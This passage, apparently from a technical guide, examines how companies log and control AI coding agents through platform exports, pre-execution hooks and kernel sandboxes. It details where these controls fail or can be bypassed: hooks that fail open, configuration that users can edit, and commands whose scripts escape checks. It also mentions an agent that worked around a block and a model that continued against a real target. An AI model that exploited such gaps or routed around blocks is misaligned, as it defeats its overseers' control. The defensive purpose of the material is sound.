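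The evaluation used mostly synthetic data, with 10,000 simulated users, 100,000 simulated agents and three kinds of workflow. It compared the proposed scheme with grouping events by trace, by time and by both. Grouping by trace did badly in the workflows with parallel jobs or many retries. It recovered a median of 6 percent of a delegation's events in the parallel workflow and 4 percent in the retry-heavy one, because it split the typical delegation into 35 and 55 unconnected pieces, respectively.

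The comparison with the stronger methods is harder to interpret. The text and the results table attribute some of the figures to different methods. The success measure penalizes missed events but not wrongly included ones, so a method that groups all events together can score perfectly. The proposed scheme scores perfectly by construction on every event the gateway sees, as the paper acknowledges. In the multi-agent workflow, each delegation happened to form one connected trace, so the simulation did not test the fragmentation that the parent links are meant to repair.

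The overhead figures come from a small deployment with real tool calls, which produced about 70,000 events. The extra fields increased the average event from 341 to 588 bytes and added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95 percent of calls. In a log the size of Elastic's, with 13 million tool calls, they would add about 3.2 gigabytes. By the paper's count, a typical search takes 6 to 14 steps to write without the new fields and 1 to 3 with them, though no analysts were timed. The argument for recording a delegation identifier doesn't depend on these results. Saving it at the time adds little overhead, and an analyst may be unable to work it out later if several requests overlap.

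### Full content or only metadata

The delegation scheme contains only metadata, meaning facts about an action without the text of prompts, files or outputs. Metadata can show that an agent read a file and sent data to a server, but usually not why. In Anthropic's incidents, only the models' written reasoning made that clear. An investigator who suspects a prompt injection needs to see the text the agent read.

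The same content makes the record dangerous to keep. A coding session contains source code, and a command's output may include passwords, access keys or customer details. Once the harness copies these into a log, everyone who can search the log can read them, and an intruder who gets into the SIEM can collect credentials from every developer at once.

By default, OpenTelemetry does not record instructions, prompts or model outputs. Users who need them can record them in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for test environments, or store them elsewhere and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data, because the company can then set different access rules for the content. Request r1 in the invented session follows this pattern. The security team can search the metadata of every session and open the text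 only when an incident requires it.

Metadata also needs checking, because developers sometimes type a password as part of a command, and file paths can contain customers' names. Redaction software replaces strings that match known access key formats, but it will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Redaction protects most if it happens on the endpoint, before the record leaves the machine. Runlayer can hide other users' prompts and tool outputs behind a placeholder while leaving the time, tool name and model visible. People with a special permission can reveal the text, so the product must be keeping the original. The placeholder therefore protects developers more from curious colleagues than from someone who steals the stored data.

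Some companies will want to keep no session records for certain staff, such as lawyers or executives working on a merger. Runlayer warns that turning off the records is not enough if its blocking hooks stay on, because those hooks still send tool inputs and outputs to its service, which decides whether to block them. Companies therefore cannot install the software for any group whose data must never leave the device.

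In the European Union, even a bare list of commands and times is personal data if it relates to an identifiable employee. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation limits such data to what a stated purpose requires and forbids further use that is incompatible with that purpose. A company that collects session records to investigate incidents therefore can't simply use them to measure developers' productivity. The company may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, but the article sets no specific number of days.

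Employment law may also give employees' representatives a veto over session records. In Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An employer with a works council would therefore normally need its agreement, or a conciliation board's ruling, before switching on session records.

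Since the European rule sets no retention period, a company has to justify its own. Runlayer sensibly treats session content as short-term data and keeps policy decisions in a separate long-term log. In the 2026 incidents, deleting transcripts after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence of Anthropic's earliest cases and probably of the Medicare intrusion. Keeping them for four months would have preserved both, but these are only the incidents that somebody found, so an ordinary employer may need to keep transcripts longer.

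## What do the AI platforms' own logs and settings cover?

A company that wants session records can start with its AI platforms, which already handle the prompts and replies of each coding session. GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all let business customers export at least some of these, and let administrators set rules for every developer from one place. The records and controls available depend on the product, the licence and several settings, many of which are off by default.

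### Audit logs, session exports and telemetry

Suppliers' audit logs mostly cover administration. Cursor's log records sign-ins, membership changes, API keys and changed settings, but not prompts, agent output or generated code, according to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*. GitHub keeps Copilot's audit log for 180 days. It covers licence and policy changes and the work of agents on GitHub's website, but not the prompts developers send from their own machines. Anthropic keeps its Activity Feed for six years, and Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题* confirms that the feed also omits prompts and replies. Any of these logs would record little more than a sign-in from the invented session. Cursor and GitHub both suggest using hooks to record what developers' agents do. Elastic used hooks to build its own record of Cursor on more than 1,100 machines.

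A session export contains the conversation itself. Anthropic and OpenAI each provide one through a Compliance API, an interface that lets a customer's software fetch records for audits, legal requests and investigations. GitHub streams prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot's cloud agents, command-line tool and code editors to the customer's SIEM. An administrator can also fetch the last 48 hours of this data.

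Telemetry is a stream of events, usually in the OpenTelemetry format, sent to a collector, which is a server that the customer runs. Claude Code, Cowork (Anthropic's agent for general office work), Codex and Copilot can send these events from the software on the laptop, while Cursor generates them on its own servers.

The table compares the four exports that can include the text of a session, and mentions other telemetry where it fills a gap.

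| | Copilot session stream | Claude Code and Cowork transcripts | Codex compliance logs | Cursor OpenTelemetry export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Yes | Yes, without the model's reasoning | Yes | Only if switched on |
| Tool calls | Yes | Yes, with text results | Yes | Only if switched on separately |
| Commands and file operations | Only as tool calls | Only as tool calls | Only as tool calls | Only as tool calls |
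| Policy decisions | No separate field | Not in transcripts; telemetry has them | Telemetry has them | No separate event for coding agents; a failed call's result may include the refusal |
| Delay | Continuous stream; GitHub gives no figure | Typically minutes | Minutes | Sent after the agent's turn ends |
| Retention | Customer's choice; 48 hours through the request interface | 6 years by default | 30 days | Customer's choice |
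| Licence | GitHub Enterprise Cloud, with managed users or data residency | Claude Enterprise | ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu | Cursor Enterprise |

All four require an enterprise licence. GitHub's managed users are accounts that the company creates and controls, so a company whose developers use their own GitHub accounts may not qualify. The stream is still in public preview. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists nine fields for each record. One field, the body, holds the whole request or response. The session, command and file path have no fields of their own, so the security team has to extract them from the body, which GitHub trims if a record exceeds 1 MB.

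Accounts differ on whether Codex's logs include sessions on a developer's own machine. PromptArmor, a security company, quotes OpenAI as saying that "usage in local environments is not available". Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Enterprise Analytics and Compliance APIs*, shows the command-line tool and the editor extension feeding the same logs as the cloud version. OpenAI (2026), describing its own use of Codex in May, says that staff activity reaches the compliance logs. Coverage may have changed between these accounts. A company can check whether its own licence covers local sessions by running a known one and looking for it in the export.

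OpenAI's 30-day retention period would have been too short for several of the 2026 incidents, and OpenAI tells customers who need longer to download the logs continuously. Anthropic's six years may be more than a European employer can justify, but administrators can set a different period. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic fills in sessions from before the customer switched recording on, so a company that switches it on only after an incident will have no transcript of that incident. With Anthropic, only the customer organisation's primary owner can switch recording on, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*.

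### What the default settings leave out

Even when it is on, Copilot's telemetry leaves out prompts, responses and the arguments of tool calls by default, according to GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring*. Claude Code's telemetry also omits prompts and arguments unless the customer changes two settings, Niemi writes for Elastic. For the invented session, the default events would show that a shell tool ran, how long it took and whether it succeeded, but not that the command was `npm test`.

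Cursor's defaults are similar. A team's administrators have to allow conversation content to be exported, then enable it for the collector, and then turn on tool arguments and results separately. Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export* gives a limit of 32 KiB for each message and 8 KiB for each side of a tool call. A long test log would lose its end, where the failures often are.

These details change quickly. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that Cursor stopped describing its export as a beta on 26 August 2026. Niemi's guide says Cowork sends full details automatically, but Anthropic now says that current versions send only metadata unless the company sets a configuration key on each device. Some older versions did send the content. A company running a mix of versions may therefore be collecting prompts from only some employees without having decided to.

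However, telemetry is the better source for policy decisions. Claude Code's events distinguish tool calls the user approved from those the harness approved automatically. Cowork's events also record the verdict of its automatic classifier, with separate values for checks that reached no verdict and checks that could not run. Cowork denies the call in both of those cases. An investigator could therefore tell whether a call was denied because the classifier judged it risky or because the check failed.

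### What administrators can enforce

Administrators write their rules on the platform, but the harness on the developer's laptop applies most of them. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session. Requirements can limit when Codex may act without asking, keep it inside its sandbox, restrict the network addresses it can reach and bar it from reading certain files. They can also list the permitted MCP servers, and Codex then disables any server whose name and identity do not both match an entry. A requirement can forbid a command or make Codex ask before running it, but it cannot approve a command in advance.

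Central settings let a company withdraw a feature without visiting each laptop. For example, an administrator can switch off Codex's control of the browser or the whole computer for a group of users. OpenAI's guide says saved changes apply immediately, but it also describes Codex using a stored copy of the rules until that copy expires. After an urgent change, the security team should therefore check which rules are actually being enforced on a few laptops.

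The guide describes this cloud delivery as "best-effort". If Codex has no valid stored copy of the rules and cannot fetch them, it starts without them. A laptop with a poor connection might then run the invented session without the company's ban on reading credentials. A company can reduce this risk by also installing the rules as a file on each machine or, on Macs, through device management. OpenAI uses all three methods for its own staff.

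If the company has done that and the ban names the credentials file, Codex's own file tools cannot open it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the sandbox should also stop `scripts/setup.js` from reading it, as long as `npm test` runs inside the sandbox. It may not, because OpenAI's own rules let common development commands run outside the sandbox without approval. On native Windows, the ban does not cover files that a shell command reads, so the script would get the credentials.

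Codex's telemetry settings are among the managed defaults, so users can change them mid-session, as PromptArmor points out. It suggests a centrally required hook as a more dependable way to record activity. GitHub, by contrast, lets an enterprise fix Copilot's telemetry settings so that developers cannot override them.

PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* includes an option that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules written by developers or stored in their projects. In the invented session, the developer's own trusted-list entry for `npm test` would then have no effect, and the company would decide whether to trust the command. The company would probably approve it, since developers run tests often. The benefit is that someone other than the developer would make the decision, and it would apply to every machine.

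Cursor reserves most of its enforcement features for Enterprise customers. Its *Security and Privacy Hardening* classifies automatic review and lists of permitted commands as best-effort guardrails, and tells customers to combine them with approvals, hooks and sandboxing, which it classifies as deterministic. By that classification, the trusted list in the invented session is one of the weaker controls.

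### Why the platform is a good place to start

The platform's record includes the developer's request and the model's replies, which an operating-system record lacks. OpenAI argues from its own experience that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and that defenders have to work out why. When OpenAI's endpoint security raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent reads the original request, the tool calls and results, the approvals and any network decisions in the Codex logs. Staff then review its analysis and decide whether the activity was expected behaviour, an honest mistake or a real threat. OpenAI is promoting its own product and gives no figures for how often the triage is right, but the analyst in the invented session did lack the kind of information these logs contain.

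With a session export, that analyst could see within minutes that the developer had asked the agent to fix a test and that the model's only edit call was for `src/invoice.js`. The export would also contain the text the agent read from project files, where an investigator would look for a prompt injection. Searching other sessions for any planted text would show whether other developers' agents had read it.

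When an agent runs in the supplier's cloud, the platform may be the only source of records, because the employer has no laptop to monitor. Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs* notes that Codex's web tasks and code reviews on GitHub send no telemetry from a device. GitHub makes its cloud agent's work fairly easy to trace. According to GitHub, the agent signs each commit, names the person who started the task as co-author and includes a link to the session log. A reviewer who finds an odd change months later can follow the link to see why the agent made it. Coverage still varies. Anthropic's export includes Cowork's cloud sessions but not Claude Code's.

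Session exports are also easy to deploy. Anthropic assembles its transcripts from the requests that Claude Code already sends, so a customer with the right licence has nothing to install. A company with thousands of laptops could have transcripts the same day, while a new monitoring program would need testing on every operating system its developers use. The supplier stores the transcripts off the laptop, so a process that damages local files cannot delete them.

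### What happened on the laptop

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says the transcripts show what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". This is the main limit of such a record. The transcript of the invented session would therefore end with the call for `npm test` and its printed output. Cursor's and Copilot's exports would not show what `scripts/setup.js` did either, even with every option switched on.

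Even the tool results in a transcript come from the product's own harness on the laptop. Anthropic can verify that its servers received a particular result, but the servers cannot check it against the machine. In the Hugging Face investigation, some transcripts showed a command other than the one that ran. Anthropic does mark one weakness of this kind by labeling earlier replies as unverified if a client sends them back as conversation history and Anthropic cannot match them to replies it captured.

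Anthropic's documentation illustrates the format with a job much like the invented one. A user asks Claude to fix a failing test, and the model calls a tool to read the test file, then ends with a message that it has updated the test. The sample contains no tool call that edits a file. Anthropic probably shortened the sample, but an investigator with a real transcript like this would have only the closing message as evidence of the edit.

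Transcripts also omit several things that investigators relied on in 2026. They never include the model's reasoning, which is how Anthropic learned that one of its models had recognised a real target and carried on. An employer could not learn this from the export. Images and PDFs appear only as placeholders, so a prompt injection inside one would be missing. Transcripts also leave out device details, the MCP server settings and the standing instructions that the harness gave the model. Anthropic's telemetry can supply the device details, and the company recommends the transcripts for content, so many customers will want both.

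Anthropic does not mask anything in the transcript text, so a cloud key that the test script printed would appear there. Cursor replaces credentials it recognises before export, but warns that its pattern matching will miss some.

The suppliers do not claim that these records are sufficient on their own. OpenAI uses Codex's logs alongside endpoint alerts, as in the triage example. Speakeasy describes the compliance logs as a way to observe usage after the fact, not to block it. In the invented session, data left the laptop three seconds after the tool call, well before a transcript would normally arrive.

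### Sessions that never reach the export

An export covers only one supplier's product, but a developer may use two or three. If Cursor edits a script in the morning and Claude Code runs it in the afternoon, Anthropic's transcript will not contain the edit. The company has to collect both exports and match them by user and time, which is harder if the accounts use different email addresses.

The platforms' logs also omit some approved sessions. Anthropic's transcripts exclude Claude Code sessions that use an API key from its developer console or run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. They exclude sessions under zero data retention too, so a company that has asked Anthropic not to store its data needs another source of session records.

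Cursor builds a local session's records after each turn from a copy on its servers, and warns that some turns may be incomplete or missing. Its export also omits the work of subagents, which a local agent starts to do part of a job. If a subagent had run `npm test` in the invented session, the export would show only that the main agent had delegated a task, along with the task's arguments and result.

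Personal accounts are harder to deal with because the employer may not know about them. A developer can sign in to a coding agent on a work laptop with a private subscription. The supplier treats that session as another customer's, so it doesn't appear in the employer's export. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* (2026) describes this as activity wholly outside the organisation's control, and adds that free and personal plans often use conversations to train models by default. Palo Alto Networks sells a product that detects such accounts and gives no figure for how common they are.

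If the developer in the invented session had used a personal account, the EDR alert would have been the same, but the analyst would have found no matching session, and the company would have had to ask the developer for the conversation. Rules delivered through the company's ChatGPT workspace would not have applied, because Codex fetches them only after the user signs in on a business plan. A requirements file installed on the laptop would still have applied.

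On machines that a company manages, suppliers let it restrict their agents to its own workspace or team. OpenAI requires its own staff to sign in to Codex through ChatGPT and to use OpenAI's workspace, which also brings their sessions into the compliance logs. Its published example puts both settings in Codex's general configuration file rather than the requirements file, so a company that copies it should make sure developers cannot change the values. Cursor offers device-management policies that tie the program to the company's team.

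Each of these restrictions covers only one product. Locking Codex and Cursor to company accounts doesn't stop employees from using an agent the company has never heard of. To find that agent, or a personal account in a product it hasn't locked, the company needs software on the laptop. Palo Alto Networks' product runs there. It uses a classifier to recognise unfamiliar agents, and in the coding tools it supports, it flags any session whose account has an email domain other than the employer's.

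## How do hooks in the agent's software check an action before it runs?

When the model asks to run a command, the harness runs the hook first and holds the command until the hook returns a result. In the invented session, the script sent its data three seconds after the model asked for `npm test`, and a hook would have run before the command started. Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor all support hooks, and several security companies have built products on them.

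### From tool call to verdict

The products differ in detail, but the sequence is much the same:

1. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to run `npm test` in the billing folder.
2. The harness looks for hooks that apply to this call.
3. It passes each of them a structured description of the call, with the tool's name, its arguments and the session identifier.
4. The hook, or a policy engine that it consults, compares the description with a set of rules and returns a verdict.
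5. The harness runs the call, asks the developer, or refuses and gives the model the reason.
6. The hook or the policy engine logs the decision.

Anthropic illustrates the second step with a hook that guards against deletions. One filter selects calls to the shell tool, and another selects commands that contain `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files. If the model outputs `rm -rf /tmp/build`, Claude Code starts the hook's script, which returns "deny". If the model outputs `npm test`, the second filter doesn't match and the script never starts. Skipping the script saves a little time, but then the script can't log the call. A company that wants a complete record needs a hook with no such filter.

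If a hook finishes without giving a verdict, Claude Code still runs its usual permission check. When several hooks apply, Claude Code runs them in parallel and follows the strictest verdict, so a developer's own hook cannot overrule a company hook that returns "deny". Mistral AI's coding agent, Vibe, instead skips the remaining hooks for a call after the first "deny", so a logging hook later in the list would not record the refused call.

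Some hooks can change a call instead of stopping it. In an example from Cursor's *Hooks*, a hook replaces the model's `npm install` command with `npm ci`, which installs only the package versions fixed in the project's lock file. The record should keep both commands, because otherwise an investigator could mistake the company's rewriting for a falsified transcript.

### Prempti and the invented session

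Prempti, released in May 2026, is a convenient example because its code is open. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* describes a small service that runs beside the agent without administrator rights or kernel changes. Prempti's hook sends each tool call to Falco's rule engine through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, and the engine returns its verdict the same way.

Suppose the developer in the invented session is using Claude Code with Prempti installed. For the first tool call, the hook would receive something like this, with invented values:

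```json
{
  "session_id": "s-0412",
  "cwd": "/home/dev/billing",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_use_id": "c1",
  "tool_input": { "command": "npm test" }
}
```

A company that wants to keep agents away from cloud credentials could write this rule in Falco's format:

```yaml
- rule: Deny cloud credentials
  desc: Block tool calls that name the cloud credentials file
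  condition: >
    (tool.name = "Read"
      and tool.file_path contains ".aws/credentials")
    or (tool.name = "Bash"
      and tool.input_command contains ".aws/credentials")
  output: >
    Company policy forbids opening the cloud credentials file (%tool.name)
  priority: CRITICAL
  source: coding_agent
  tags: [coding_agent_deny]
```

The condition specifies which calls the rule applies to, and the tag on the last line makes the rule refuse them. The command `npm test` doesn't refer to the credentials file, so the rule doesn't match. The call proceeds, and the script then opens the file.

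The result would be different if the model had tried to open the file itself, using Claude Code's reading tool. The rule would match, and the harness would receive this verdict:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "Company policy forbids opening the cloud credentials file (Read)"
  }
}
```

The reason comes from the rule's output line. Prempti's developers intend that line for the model as well as the log, so the agent can tell the user why it stopped.

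A company wouldn't have to write this rule, because Prempti's default rules already block access to cloud credentials, private keys and similar files. Other default rules require the developer's approval before the agent accesses files outside the project folder, or check for attempts to turn off the agent's sandbox or tamper with its hooks.

Rules that match text are easy to read but hard to get exactly right. Grasso's example blocks commands that feed content straight into a shell, and lists three ways of writing such a command. CNCF's published version lists seven. Both would also block a harmless command that pipes a file into `sha256sum`, a program for computing checksums, because the program's name begins with `sh`.

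Mistakes like these are a good reason to start in Prempti's log-only monitor mode, as Grasso recommends. Prempti enforces its rules by default, so a security team has to choose monitor mode. According to Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents*, the logs stay on the developer's machine unless the company forwards them with its own software.

### Deciding on the laptop or elsewhere

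Prempti runs entirely on the laptop, so it can evaluate a tool call without a network connection, and the call's contents don't have to leave the machine. However, its engine uses only the contents of the call and Prempti's rules. It can't check, for instance, whether a package the agent is about to install was added to a list of malicious software an hour ago.

The opposite design sends every action to the supplier. The security company DeepKeep announced such a product for Cursor and Claude Code. Its hooks send prompts, shell commands, file reads and MCP tool calls to DeepKeep's system, which decides whether to allow, block or audit each one, according to Help Net Security's *DeepKeep’s AI Lens flags coding agent data leaks and routes destructive commands*. DeepKeep says destructive commands go to a person for approval. A remote system can apply a new rule to every laptop at once, but its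 operator also continuously receives data on what the customer's developers and agents are doing.

Endor Labs, which sells a similar product, combines the two designs. Its hook checks most actions on the laptop against a stored copy of the customer's policies. It queries Endor Labs' servers only when a verdict needs outside data, such as the list of malicious packages. A customer can also switch on what Endor Labs calls an AI judge, in which case the hook sends shell commands to Endor Labs, where a language model labels them benign, in need of review or suspicious. The hook prompts the developer about commands that need review and blocks suspicious ones. It redacts the data before sending it, but it does so by pattern matching, which can miss sensitive text.

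Endor Labs' hook refreshes its stored copy of the policy only when a session starts, so an urgent new rule does not reach a session that is already running. Endor Labs advises customers to tell developers to restart the agent after a policy change.

Since the harness waits for the hook, every check also lengthens the session. Endor Labs gives its hook up to 5 seconds for each event, or up to 10 with the AI judge, though a local text comparison should take far less. But a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin's account of Codex. Over 300 calls, a 50-millisecond check would add 15 seconds, while one that took the full 5 seconds each time would add 25 minutes.

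Companies that use several kinds of agent have another reason to separate the decision from the laptop. Obsidian Security announced a central engine in November 2026 that serves several enforcement points, which makes it a commercial version of NIST's distinction between deciding and enforcing. Help Net Security's *Obsidian expands AI agent security with runtime policy enforcement* describes three routes into it:

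- Coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, come under the same policies from one console.
- A proxy between agents and business applications such as Salesforce and Slack checks MCP tool calls before they reach the application.
- A programming interface lets customers' own gateways and agent software send in an action, receive a verdict with a reason, and enforce it.

Obsidian says the engine checks who the agent is acting for, what that person may access and how the company has classified the data. Its example policy blocks highly sensitive files for any agent acting for someone outside the executive team. A Prempti rule could not express this without a source for the employee's role and the file's classification. Obsidian also argues that when companies rewrite the same policy for each gateway, the copies become inconsistent over time. These claims come from a product announcement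 that includes no measurements of accuracy or delay. With a shared engine, a badly written rule would take effect at every enforcement point.

### When the hook fails

A hook can crash, time out or lose its connection to a remote engine. The harness then has no verdict and needs a default. A control fails open if the harness lets the action run, and fails closed if the harness blocks it.

The documentation from Anthropic, GitHub and Cursor shows that similar hooks fail in different ways. A command hook in the table starts a program on the laptop, while an HTTP hook sends the description to a web address.

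| Hook that runs before a tool call | Crash or error | Timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, command or HTTP hook | Open by default; closed if the customer sets it to block | Same |
| Copilot, command hook | Closed | Open, even for hooks that an administrator installed |
| Copilot, HTTP hook | Open | Open |
| Cursor, command hook | Open by default; closed if the customer sets it to block | Same |

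When a hook fails open, the call still goes through the harness's own permission rules. In the invented session, those rules would not stop the call, because `npm test` is on the developer's trusted list.

Unix programs conventionally report failure with exit code 1, but in Claude Code and Cursor a hook uses code 2 to block a call. Both normally treat code 1 as a fault in the hook and let the call proceed, whereas Copilot refuses the call on any code other than zero. Copilot's command-line tool also reads hooks from a project's Claude Code settings, so a script that exits with code 1 to refuse a command could block it in Copilot but let it through in Claude Code.

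A mistyped path has a similar effect. If the hook's script doesn't exist, Claude Code by default shows an error notice and runs the command anyway. Since version 2.1.295, customers can set command and HTTP hooks to block on failure. Anthropic suggests testing the setting by leaving the script out and asking the agent to run `ls`, which only lists files. If the setting works, Claude Code blocks the command.

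Endor Labs designed its hook to fail open, meaning that actions can still run when the hook fails, and promises customers that "a hook problem never blocks a developer". The exception is a damaged policy file, which makes the hook fall back on built-in rules. If the AI judge doesn't answer, ordinary pattern rules still apply, but the hook allows any commands that a customer wrote a rule specifically to send to the judge, even though these are the ones the customer thought most needed judgement.

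When Endor Labs' hook cannot run at all, the action goes ahead and the event does not appear in the customer's list of policy violations, so the customer cannot tell from that list that the check didn't run.

Failing open is reasonable for a hook that only collects records. Failing closed is better for a ban on reading credentials, particularly if the engine runs on the laptop and has few ways to fail. If the engine is remote, failing closed means that an outage would stop every agent in the company from using the tools the engine covers. A lost internet connection matters less, because an agent whose model runs on the supplier's servers can't do much without one anyway.

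### Who may edit the hook

A hook's configuration determines which program runs and for which tool calls, so anyone who can change it can weaken the control. Cursor, for example, accepts hooks at the enterprise, team, project and individual user levels. A project's hooks are shared along with its code, which is convenient, but anyone whose changes to the project are accepted can alter the hooks.

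The suppliers therefore let administrators install hooks that ordinary users cannot switch off. In Claude Code, an administrator can also block hooks from users and projects. Copilot requires the company's policy files on Mac and Linux to belong to the system's administrator account, and does not let other accounts write to them. Prempti, by contrast, runs under the developer's account and keeps its custom rules in the developer's home folder, where programs running under the same account can normally change them.

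A hook is also a program that runs with the developer's permissions, so a hook from a stranger's project is a risk. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex requires the user to review any hook that an administrator didn't supply, and it stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved definition. If the definition changes, Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. This protects the user from malicious hooks, but it also disables a user-reviewed security hook after an edit until the user repeats the review. Administrators can avoid the problem by supplying the hook centrally, though OpenAI leaves them to install the script on each machine.

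### What hooks are good at

The main advantage of a hook is that it runs before the action and receives a clear description of the request. The description names the tool and its arguments, so a rule can treat reading a file differently from editing it. Claude Code also converts file paths to their full form before the hook checks them, so the rule's author doesn't have to list every way to write the same path. If the agent delegates work to a subagent, the company's hooks also run there and receive the subagent's identifier.

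A hook can also explain why it blocked an action. Endor Labs describes a session in which a developer asked an agent to install a package that was on its list of malicious software. The hook blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran, and its message cited the evidence and told the agent not to work around the block. The agent stopped and reported this to the developer. In the case that Sophos recorded, Codex responded to a block by trying another Windows utility. Two sessions with different agents can't show that the explanation made the difference, and one of them comes from a supplier's own documentation. Still, a model can act on a reason if it receives one, and an ordinary "access denied" from the operating system explains very little.

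Hooks can inspect results as well as requests. Cato Networks' *Configuring the Coding Agents Policy* describes rules that scan a tool's output for passwords and prompt injection and can block it before it reaches the model. Blocking the output can't undo what the tool has already done, as OpenAI points out about its own hooks, but it may keep a password out of the conversation that the harness sends to the model's supplier.

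Hooks are part of the harness, so they need no kernel component and the same design works on several operating systems. Prempti supports Claude Code on Linux, macOS and Windows, but the rules may need changes. On Windows, Claude Code passes file paths with backslashes, and if Git Bash is missing, its shell tool is called PowerShell instead of Bash. The sample credentials rule checks for forward slashes and a tool named Bash, so it could easily match nothing on a Windows machine without Git Bash.

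### Where hooks fall short

A hook runs only if the harness calls it. When a user uses @ to mention a file in a prompt, Claude Code by default inserts the file's contents without a tool call, so no hook runs. Anthropic recommends a permission rule to cover such files. In Cursor's cloud version, hooks don't run during early turns in which the agent has read-only access. In documentation from May 2026, OpenAI warned that Codex's hooks did not yet cover all shell commands or built-in tools, and called the hooks "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary".

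An agent that a product doesn't support may have no working hook. Endor Labs enforces policies in five agents, including the four main ones covered here. It can find others on a laptop, such as Gemini CLI, but lists them as not governed.

The same verdict can have different effects in different supported agents. According to Endor Labs, an "ask" verdict, which requests permission, pauses a tool call in Claude Code. In Cursor it pauses shell commands and MCP tool calls but blocks file reads. Codex runs the call, sends the developer a message and instructs the model to seek confirmation. Copilot shows a prompt in VS Code, but its command-line tool ignores the request and runs the call. A security team that writes one policy for all four should not assume that "ask" always means a person was asked. For a serious risk, "deny" is safer, because all four enforce it on the calls their hooks cover.

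The most important limit is still that a hook checks a command, such as `npm test`, but not the script it starts. Endor Labs acknowledges that its policies match commands and patterns, not their final effect, and says that hard guarantees require isolation at the operating-system, system-call or sandbox level. Prempti's developers likewise describe their project as a complement to a sandbox. Claude Code has a hook that reports changes to a chosen file by any program, but it runs after the change and cannot prevent it.

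A company could tighten its rules so that the harness asks the developer before every test run, but the developer would see the same two-word command that the hook receives and would almost certainly approve it. A more useful hook might rewrite the command to run the tests in a sandbox, which could stop the script from opening the credentials file.

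## How can the operating system record and stop an action?

In the invented session, a sandbox could have stopped `scripts/setup.js` because the script can't open a file or reach a server without the kernel. The kernel handled every request from the test runner and its scripts, and could have refused any of them.

### The invented session as system calls

On Linux, the steps from the tool call to the upload would look roughly like this:

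| Step | System calls | What the kernel can record | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness starts a shell | `clone`, `execve` | The harness started process 4120 under the developer's account | That a model asked for it |
| The shell runs npm | `execve` | Process 4120 now runs npm, with the argument `test` | What the developer wanted fixed |
| npm starts the setup script | `clone`, `execve` | Process 4127, started by 4120, runs `node scripts/setup.js` | What the script is for |
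| The script opens the credentials file | `openat` | The file's path, and that the access is read-only | Which systems the key inside can reach |
| The script reads the file | `read` | The number of bytes | What the script will do with them |
| The script connects to a server | `socket`, `connect` | Address 203.0.113.25, port 443 | Who runs the server |
| The script sends data | `write` | 2,310 bytes | The content, if the script encrypted it first |

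The first two rows share a process number because a shell with only one command to run often replaces itself with that command. An analyst who looked up process 4120 by its last known name would find npm and might miss the shell.

These are only the interesting calls. Node opens many of its own files when it starts, so if a monitor recorded every call, the read of the credentials file would be hard to find among thousands of harmless reads. Most products therefore record program starts, outgoing connections and access to a chosen list of files.

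The fourth row shows the main advantage of a kernel rule over a hook, which receives only the text `npm test`. The kernel has to find the actual file before opening it, so the rule works no matter which program makes the request or how the programmer wrote the path.

### Linux

Linux has several mechanisms for watching or refusing these requests, and they differ in what a rule can refer to.

Security-module hooks are checkpoints inside the kernel, unrelated to the hooks in an agent's harness. The kernel reaches one after identifying the file, program or address a request concerns and before carrying out the request. Modules such as SELinux and AppArmor apply their rules there, and since 2020 administrators have also been able to attach eBPF programs. If an eBPF program returns an error, the kernel refuses the request, so a script trying to open a file gets "permission denied".

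An eBPF program can also run at the start or end of a system call. This works well for collecting records, but it is a poor way to decide whether to allow the call, because the arguments seen at the start may change before the kernel uses them. Loading eBPF programs normally requires administrator rights, so eBPF suits a company's security team better than a harness running under the developer's account.

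Seccomp is a simpler filter that a process applies to itself and that its child processes inherit. It checks each system call's identifying number and any plain numeric arguments. A file path reaches the kernel as a pointer to text in memory, which seccomp does not follow. Seccomp can therefore forbid a whole kind of request, such as mounting a disk, but it cannot block access to the credentials file alone.

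Landlock lets any process restrict itself without administrator rights (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). The process lists the folders and network ports it needs, and the kernel refuses any other access of the kinds the list covers. Every process it starts afterwards inherits these limits. Processes can add further limits but can't remove existing ones. A harness could therefore start a child process that restricts itself before running `npm test`.

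For the invented session, a minimal list might be:

- Read files and run programs in `/usr`.
- Read and write in `/home/dev/billing` and `/tmp`.
- Connect to other machines on TCP port 443.

The credentials file needs no rule because it is outside the listed folders. A real list would be longer, since many developers keep Node and its package cache in their home folder. Allowing the whole home folder would also allow access to the credentials, because Landlock has no rule for excluding one file from an allowed folder. Salaün recommends granting access to the narrowest folders possible.

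Landlock's network rules specify ports but not addresses. Port 443 carries almost all encrypted web traffic, so the third rule would permit both the connection to 203.0.113.25 and a download from the company's own package server. To tell the two apart, the company needs another control, such as a proxy that every connection must pass through.

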